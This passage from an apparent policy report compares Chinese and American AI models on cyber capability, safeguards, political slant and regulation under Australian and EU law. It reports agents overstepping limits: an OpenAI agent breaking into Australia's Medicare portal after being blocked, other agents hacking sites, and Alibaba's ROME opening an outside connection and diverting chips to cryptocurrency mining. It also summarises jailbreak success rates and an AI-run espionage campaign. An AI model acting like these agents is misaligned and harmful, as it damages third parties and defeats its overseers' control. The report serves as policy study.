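Other measurements give shorter lags, so eight months looks like the upper end of a plausible range. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open models at four to six months in the first half of 2026, and UK AISI found V4 Pro five months behind on short cyber tasks. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the gap between the countries widening, with an index by the firm Artificial Analysis that shows it staying roughly constant. In July CAISI itself judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2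 about as capable as an American model released six months earlier.

CAISI's result on price had reversed since 2025. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This result also depends on the choice of comparison, because CAISI had excluded American models that cost much more per token. In UK AISI's comparison with expensive models, one long simulated attack cost about $85 at list prices with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far than the Claude models, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

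### Kimi K3 on simulated attacks

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's launch, covering only its hacking ability. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a version of the software that contains it, along with the patch, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the top American models as 76.2%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20.

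These American models, unnamed in the assessment, were the strongest available. CAISI had also run ExploitBench that month on earlier models with their system-level safeguards off, and Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one set of results and 24% in the other, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable. Still, K3 seems to have been much closer to already publicly released American models than the headline suggests.

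In the other test, "The Last Ones", the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the best two closed models completed it in six and seven of theirs. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

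The simulated network had no defenders, didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a route its builders had put there on purpose. Many businesses have small, weakly defended systems, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack such systems on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in.

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters on requests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This was the right way to measure capability, but a criminal who signs up for an American model gets it with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The test scores therefore overstate how much more useful a public American model would be to an attacker than K3, and on some tasks K3 may be more useful.

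TechInformed reports that K3, whose weights have been online since 27 July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and a licence that allows anyone to modify it. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so running K3 privately requires a rack of specialised servers. Most users will rely on a hosting company, which can add its own filters.

### Which risks remain when the weights run locally

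Critics of Chinese models raise four security concerns: that user data goes to China, that the models refuse too few harmful requests, that their answers are politically slanted, and that the code they write contains hidden flaws. Running the weights on one's own machine removes only the first concern.

The worry about user data applies to DeepSeek's app and website. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) alleged that the app siphoned user data to China, and DeepSeek has said in its privacy policy that it stores user data there. The best evidence of mishandling comes from South Korea, whose privacy regulator found in April 2025 that the app had sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate in Beijing without users' consent.

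Many governments acted before that finding. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices, several South Korean ministries blocked it, and Texas became the first of several American states to ban it from state devices. Italy's privacy regulator went further and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In response to the bans, China's foreign ministry said that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and accused the governments of politicising trade and technology. This doesn't fully answer the concern, because Chinese law can oblige companies to help the intelligence services, so a demand for data on those grounds would be legal.

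Anyone who hosts the model on their own servers sends no data to DeepSeek. Microsoft made this distinction in 2025, when it offered R1 to customers from its own data centres but barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app. A device ban that covers only the app and website is a sensible response to the data problem, but it doesn't change how the model behaves for people who get it from another host.

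Weak refusals remain a problem when people host these models themselves. CAISI ran the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it controlled, so its results apply directly to self-hosted models. Self-hosting can make the problem worse, because the user loses DeepSeek's own filter and can undo the refusal training.

The political slant also survives, though it varies by language. In the September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated party narratives at a rate of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later with a larger set of questions, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. China's content rules are the obvious cause.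 Someone with the weights can train much of the slant away, as the American search company Perplexity set out to do with R1 in February 2025.

The evidence for hidden flaws in code comes mainly from CrowdStrike, an American security company, which published its tests of R1 in November 2025. Its researchers gave the model ordinary programming tasks and varied the description of the customer. When the prompt contained no politically sensitive terms, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws. When it described an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

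CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so self-hosting does not protect against these flaws. Its researchers suggested that training R1 to avoid certain political subjects had damaged its work on anything that mentioned them, which is plausible but unproven. They did not claim that DeepSeek had planted the flaws. CrowdStrike sells security products, and the result would be more convincing if a laboratory without a commercial interest repeated it on newer models. The 19% figure probably matters more to most users, because it means they should check the code whatever the prompt mentions.

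### Telling open weights apart from nationality

These tests link political slant to China more clearly than any other concern. Tests of Western open-weight models show that weak refusals are much less closely linked to China.

Researchers at Cisco, an American network equipment company, ran the same automated attacks on eight open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), they found all eight highly susceptible to manipulation. Attacks succeeded two to ten times as often when the attacker kept up a conversation as when they sent a single request. Success rates in the longer conversations ranged from about 26% for Google's Gemma to about 93% for a model from the French company Mistral. The version of Gemma tested was tiny, so its low rate may reflect a failure to follow complicated attacks rather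 than better safeguards.

OpenAI ran a harsher test on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the resulting model still fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 model. On biology, it was level with or marginally above the best existing open models, a group that included DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in finding that the model added little risk. But if the finding is right, the American model and its Chinese rivals offered about the same help to someone determined to misuse them in biology.

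CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), however, found that a Chinese model resisted many attacks. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. It held out longer than other open models against attacks that CAISI's software adapted to it, though not as long as the American closed models. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. A year earlier, R1-0528 had complied with 94% of malicious requests when jailbroken, though CAISI used different questions in that test.

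GLM-5.2 did badly on other tests. When CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese ones. For these safeguard tests, unlike the tests of hacking ability, CAISI left the American models' filters on and gave the open models none. That matches what users of each would get, but it means CAISI compared a complete American service with a bare Chinese model. Some of the difference would disappear if a company hosted GLM-5.2 behind its own filters.

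The choice of American models also affects the comparison. MeriTalk (2025) points out that the DeepSeek evaluation left out xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful content. Including Grok might well have narrowed the gap. But the evaluation did include the American model gpt-oss. That is some evidence that a developer can publish a model's weights and still train it to refuse more firmly than DeepSeek's models do, at least when people only type prompts.

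### Use by the Chinese military

A senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and defence industry. Reuters then examined procurement notices, patents and research papers. In October 2025 it reported a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and an autonomous military vehicle that its state-owned maker, Norinco, advertised as running on DeepSeek's technology. These reports are good evidence that the Chinese military wants to use DeepSeek's models, but much weaker evidence about how well any such system works or whether DeepSeek took part. The army could have used the models without DeepSeek's help, because anyone can download the weights.

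American developers' models also have military uses. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Before DeepSeek became well known, Chinese researchers with links to the army had built a military intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, Reuters reported in November 2024. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation, but it could not take the model back.

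## Attacks and accidents that crossed borders

Two of the best-known attacks by AI models on organisations abroad involved American models, although government testers found most of the Chinese models easier to misuse than American ones. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies in several countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accidentally broke into an Australian government website, without being told to attack anything. The public knows about both cases because the developers chose to report them, though apparently no law required them to.

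### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified authorities and affected organisations. The group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a handful of them.

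People picked the targets, and Claude did most of the work that followed, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At its busiest, the operation sent several requests a second, far faster than a person could type them.

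That percentage seems to leave out the preparation. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work. Klein estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. That estimate is more useful than the percentage because it describes a large saving in labour for a group that already had the skills.

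Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but did not explain why in its report. Klein later told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had further evidence that he couldn't disclose. Working hours are easy to fake. The overlap in infrastructure would be better evidence, but outsiders can't examine it.

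The day after the announcement, Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report. He objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Beijing routinely denies such accusations, so the denial is weak evidence of whether this one is true.

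Several Western researchers also criticised the lack of evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other defenders use to look for the same intruder. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne made the same criticism in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. SC Media listed other support that was missing when Anthropic published, such as statements from victims, governments or independent researchers. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and laboratories that had information-sharing agreements with it. That may help those organisations defend themselves, but it doesn't let the public judge the attribution.

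Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further, telling an American senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic does favour regulation, and LeCun worked for a competitor, but neither fact settles whether the attack took place.

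Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use Claude, a closely watched American service, when it could run a model privately. She suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at hacking, since open models were still well behind on cyber skills in 2025.

Anthropic's account of what Claude did is believable because the company had the logs and was admitting that its own safeguards had failed. The case against the Chinese state is plausible, but it depends largely on Anthropic's word.

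### The break-in at Medicare's statistics portal

OpenAI asked an unreleased agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get information from the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency Services Australia ran the portal, which held aggregate figures that researchers used. When the portal blocked its access to some of the information, the agent found a way in.

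OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and written a small test file to the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or login details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timing from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November 2026.

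| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
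| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

For at least 34 days, OpenAI knew about a flaw in a foreign government's website that anyone else could have found and used. OpenAI took 29 of those days to email Services Australia, and the agency's handling of the email took up the other five. The agency had not noticed the intrusion on its own. On 18 September, its security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

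Documents released in November show that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before turning to Medicare. This casts doubt on Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles's description, reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, of the agent's visits to the institute's website and two other government sites as "entirely normal".

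A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but would now notify victims even if its information was incomplete. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

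OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the previous 83 days, but the alarm didn't stop the agent from getting in.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it searched its old records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. It also paused some of its training after the summer's incidents. Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no similar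 case involving Australian government sites. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, published by the Ukrainian outlet bzh.life.

### Which laws applied to Anthropic and OpenAI

Both developers are American, and the US government had far more power over them than the governments of the countries where their models did harm.

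| | GTG-1002 | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed | A handful of organisations that Anthropic did not name | Services Australia, with no known loss of personal data |
| Which safeguard failed | Claude's trained refusals; monitoring caught the group, but only after some break-ins | Limits on the agent's actions online, and monitoring of its test runs |
| Whose law bound the developer | American law, with no clear duty to publish | American law, and Australian hacking law if a person intended the access |
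| Who could compel disclosure | American courts and Congress | American courts and Congress; Australian authorities mainly for people and records in Australia |

California's SB 53 was not yet in force when Anthropic published its report, but it was by June 2026. Its duty to report incidents mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it very probably didn't cover the Medicare breach. Even when the duty applies, the developer reports to California, so a victim in Canberra may not be told.

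The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify about GTG-1002, and the company's Logan Graham took part in the hearing on 17 December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2025). Congress can also subpoena American companies, but the foreign governments whose agencies the hackers had targeted had no comparable power to summon Anthropic's staff from San Francisco.

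Australian law covered hacking more fully than it covered notifying the victim. The country's breach notification scheme puts duties on organisations that hold personal information, which here would have been Services Australia, not OpenAI. Its hacking offences can cover acts abroad that have results in Australia, but the basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Intent and knowledge are hard to prove when an agent breaks in without being told to.

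The government has not said clearly whether OpenAI broke the law. Albanese avoided a direct answer when reporters asked him, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of other outlets' reports, states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, a procedural reason that leaves the legal question open.

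CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims. Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring notification. The Australian committee could not realistically have forced Altman to fly in from California, but Australia had some leverage because AI companies want it to relax its copyright rules so that they can train on Australian books and music. That gives them a reason to stay on good terms with its politicians.

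### Australia's plan for mandatory reporting

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". Australia's AI Safety Institute would test models independently. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It has not published the full review.

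The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, which asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit. The eighth asks officials to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that does harm and fail to take reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company had intended the break-in.

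It would also give companies that expect prosecution a reason to search their records less carefully. Australia knows about the Medicare breach because OpenAI spent a great deal of money searching its own records and reported what it found. The fourth recommendation partly addresses this problem by suggesting legal protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how agencies can use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants criminal liability for the people in charge of AI companies, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to work. The two ideas are compatible if the protection covers prompt reports and the criminal penalties apply to people who conceal an incident or ignore a known danger.

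OpenAI has an Australian team and wants to expand, so it would have to take such a law seriously. A Chinese laboratory that only publishes weights might not, because Australia, like California, would struggle to collect a penalty from it.

### What Chinese developers have disclosed

Public accounts of such incidents from Chinese developers seem to be rarer, but one is as frank as any from American laboratories. *Let It Flow* (2025), by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the training of ROME, a model that writes code and uses software tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, including attempts to probe internal networks and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts continued, and when the researchers compared their timing with the training logs, they found that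 the model was responsible.

In one case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have allowed remote access to the server. It had also diverted some of its training chips to mining cryptocurrency. None of its tasks required either action. In response, the team built training examples that taught the model to choose safe actions. They wrote that current models remained "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability".

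The paper gives no date for the episode, doesn't say who controlled the outside computer and mentions no report to a regulator. The costs it describes fell on the company whose servers the agent was using, so this was not a cross-border attack like the one on Medicare. But the underlying failure was similar, because an agent in development went beyond its task and the limits its developers had set, and the developers found out from something other than their routine checks on its training.

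ROME shows that Chinese developers have had such incidents, but not how often. They may well have had fewer serious ones. They have less computing power, so they probably run fewer agents, and in July Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models.

Developers also find more incidents when they search for them. OpenAI missed the Medicare breach for almost two months, even though the evidence was in its own records. By October its review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. Moonshot, which was already short of computing capacity in July, would struggle to spare that many processors to search old logs.

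For misuse by outsiders, the bigger difference is between open and closed models. Anthropic could catch GTG-1002 because Claude ran on the company's own servers, but Moonshot could not have seen the same attack if it had been run on a downloaded copy of Kimi. American companies have published several reports on misuse, including OpenAI's in February 2025 about a Chinese surveillance tool, partly because they can see how their closed models are used.

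Weaker legal duties explain at most part of the difference, since the American laboratories disclosed most of these incidents voluntarily. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. It is unclear how that rule applies to an AI agent that attacks someone abroad. Chinese regulators don't have to publish the reports they receive, so they may know of incidents that the public doesn't. The promised duty for AI developers to disclose incidents could make more of them public, and the American and Chinese governments could at least warn each other through the incident channel they announced in September.

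The lack of known foreign victims of Chinese AI agents is weak evidence that there are none. Services Australia did not notice an intrusion into its portal until the American company responsible wrote to it. If a Chinese laboratory's agent had got in the same way and the laboratory had kept quiet, Australia would probably still not know.

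## The EU AI Act and developers outside Europe

The European Union already has the kind of reporting duty that Australia is planning. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires both European and foreign developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office.

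However, there is no public case of the Commission using that power to force a laboratory that only publishes weights to change or withdraw a model.

### What the Act requires of a developer

Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers any provider, usually the developer, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that "placing on the market" includes giving a model away, if this is done in the course of a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service would struggle to argue that it isn't acting commercially.

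In its guidelines, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed under Article 51 to pose a "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of California's. Training DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, took about a third of the EU threshold.

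| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

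The exemption for open-source models in Article 53 is fairly narrow. It requires a free licence and public parameters, leaves the copyright duties in place and, as Arab48 (2026) points out, does not apply to models with systemic risk. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, in writing, before placing its model on the EU market. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the AI Office's questions and must resign if the developer breaks the Act. This gives regulators a contact in the EU, but fines under Article 101 apply to the developer, not its representative.

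高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the powers that took effect in August 2026. The AI Office can request documents (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), order corrective measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Below a turnover of €500 million, the higher limit is €15 million, so a start-up with sales of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of a year's revenue.

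### A Chinese model on a European server

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou trains a model with 60 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The developer puts the weights in a public repository under a free licence. A software company in Lyon downloads them, trains the model further on a billion tokens of French legal text, and sells the result as a chatbot for lawyers.

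The Hangzhou developer has placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market, because the Commission's guidelines count offering a model for public download as placing it on the market. The developer must meet every duty in the table, including the tests and the incident reports. It also needs a representative in the EU, even if it has no office or paying customers there.

The Lyon company has far fewer duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only in certain cases. The guidelines' main test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. To reach that threshold, the Lyon company would have had to train on about ten trillion tokens, ten thousand times as many as it used. As the supplier of a chatbot, it must still do things such as telling users that they are talking to an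 AI. But it doesn't have to test whether the model helps with weapons or hacking, so if the Hangzhou developer ignores its duties, nobody in Europe has to carry them out.

The answer changes if the developer's licence clearly excludes the EU. Under the guidelines, the Lyon company would then become the model's provider as soon as it built the model into a product for the European market. This small software business would have to meet all the safety duties for a model it did not train, and would probably have to stop using it. The rule at least places responsibility on a company the Commission can take action against.

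If the Commission suspected the model was dangerous, it could start by testing the model. Open weights make this easier, since officials can download the model without the developer's help. If the tests confirmed a serious risk, the Commission could order the developer to fix or withdraw the model. A cooperative developer would take down the weights and perhaps publish a safer version.

The order could not stop copies of the model from running in Lyon, on private laptops or on any website outside the EU that had copied the files. French authorities could act against the chatbot under the Act's separate rules for AI systems that present a risk, because the company that runs it is in France. But the Act doesn't regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

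A developer that refused the order would face a fine, but the Commission, like California, would struggle to collect it if the developer had no assets or customers in the EU. The worst practical consequence for such a developer may be that it cannot open an office in Europe later.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. One set of questions covered safety, including outside evaluations, protection of the models and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act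 Investigatory Powers* explains that the copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The Commission did not name the companies at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026), but she did not publicly identify the Chinese companies. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said that about ten companies had received safety questions and about 20 had received copyright questions, but not which questions the Chinese companies got.

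The safety questions went to the companies with the most advanced models. A Chinese company on that list would probably have to explain how it tests a model for dangers that Chinese law barely covers, while one on the copyright list may only have to publish an overdue summary. It is also not known whether any of the Chinese companies replied.

The Commission's public follow-up has focused on American developers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer or ordered any model off the market under its new powers.

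The AI Office is small for its task. Earlier in the year, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor developers, including DeepSeek. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test models itself. Until those are ready, it depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it. An open letter summarised by Uuk calls for the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing and test results. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post.

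### The Code of Practice and the missing Chinese signatures

Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to set out how they assess systemic risks, to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and to send the AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to protect a model's weights from theft, but only until they publish those weights.

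Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter and that Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have signed. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still meet their legal duties in some other way.

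A separate code covers the labelling of AI-generated content. Around 190 organisations had signed it by early August 2026. Zhang Ying (2026), writing on Huxiu, notes that China's main model developers were all absent and that the computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese-funded company identified among the signatories. She thinks that if Chinese developers sign in order to expand in Europe, Beijing may restrict the export of their best weights, and that if they don't, they face higher compliance costs and have no say in the rules. Beijing's draft export list, published two months later, strengthens her point about export restrictions.

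There is also no public evidence that a Chinese developer has appointed a representative under Article 54. The Act doesn't require developers to announce the appointment publicly, so one of them may well have made it. Mätzler, whose firm offers this service, writes that the AI Office now expects developers to have appointed a representative.

### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

European regulators have already tried to apply data-protection law to a Chinese AI company with no base in Europe. On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The company had 20 days to answer, according to the Garante's *AI* (2025).

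DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, did not apply to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, rejected this argument. Officials had found that the website still worked in Italy and that registered users could still log in. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so the Garante held that DeepSeek was bound whether or not it regarded Italy as a market.

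The Garante found that DeepSeek had not answered its main questions, had published an incomplete privacy policy only in English, and had not appointed an EU representative, which the GDPR requires much as the AI Act does. It banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation.

The order had less practical effect than headlines about a ban suggested. DeepSeek had removed the app from the stores before the order was issued. Dataconomy (2025) reported that some people who had already installed it were still getting answers, and that others might get around the restriction with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The order did not mention the model's weights, so an Italian company could keep running R1 on its own servers.

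OpenAI had reacted quite differently to a similar order from the Garante in 2023. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy notices and controls, and restored the service about four weeks later. OpenAI had far more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek did. But DeepSeek has cooperated with Italy's competition regulator, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company made binding commitments to warn users better about false answers. That was a small concession, and it suggests that a Chinese developer will accept a European rule when compliance is easy.

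In May 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Apple and Google then had to review her report and decide whether to remove the app. No public announcement of a removal seems to have followed.

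This approach is attractive because Apple and Google have assets and customers in Europe. The Commission used it again on 2 December 2026, when the EU's ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images took effect. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission asked both app stores, Google Search and Meta how they kept such apps from spreading. Applying a similar approach to websites that host model weights could slow the spread of a dangerous model, but only while most people downloaded it from a few large sites.

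### Do foreign companies follow EU rules elsewhere?

The EU's rules could affect a model used in Brazil or Japan if the developer decided to follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In her account, it depends on a market too valuable to leave, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and a product that is expensive to make in separate versions. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the GDPR to its customers worldwide.

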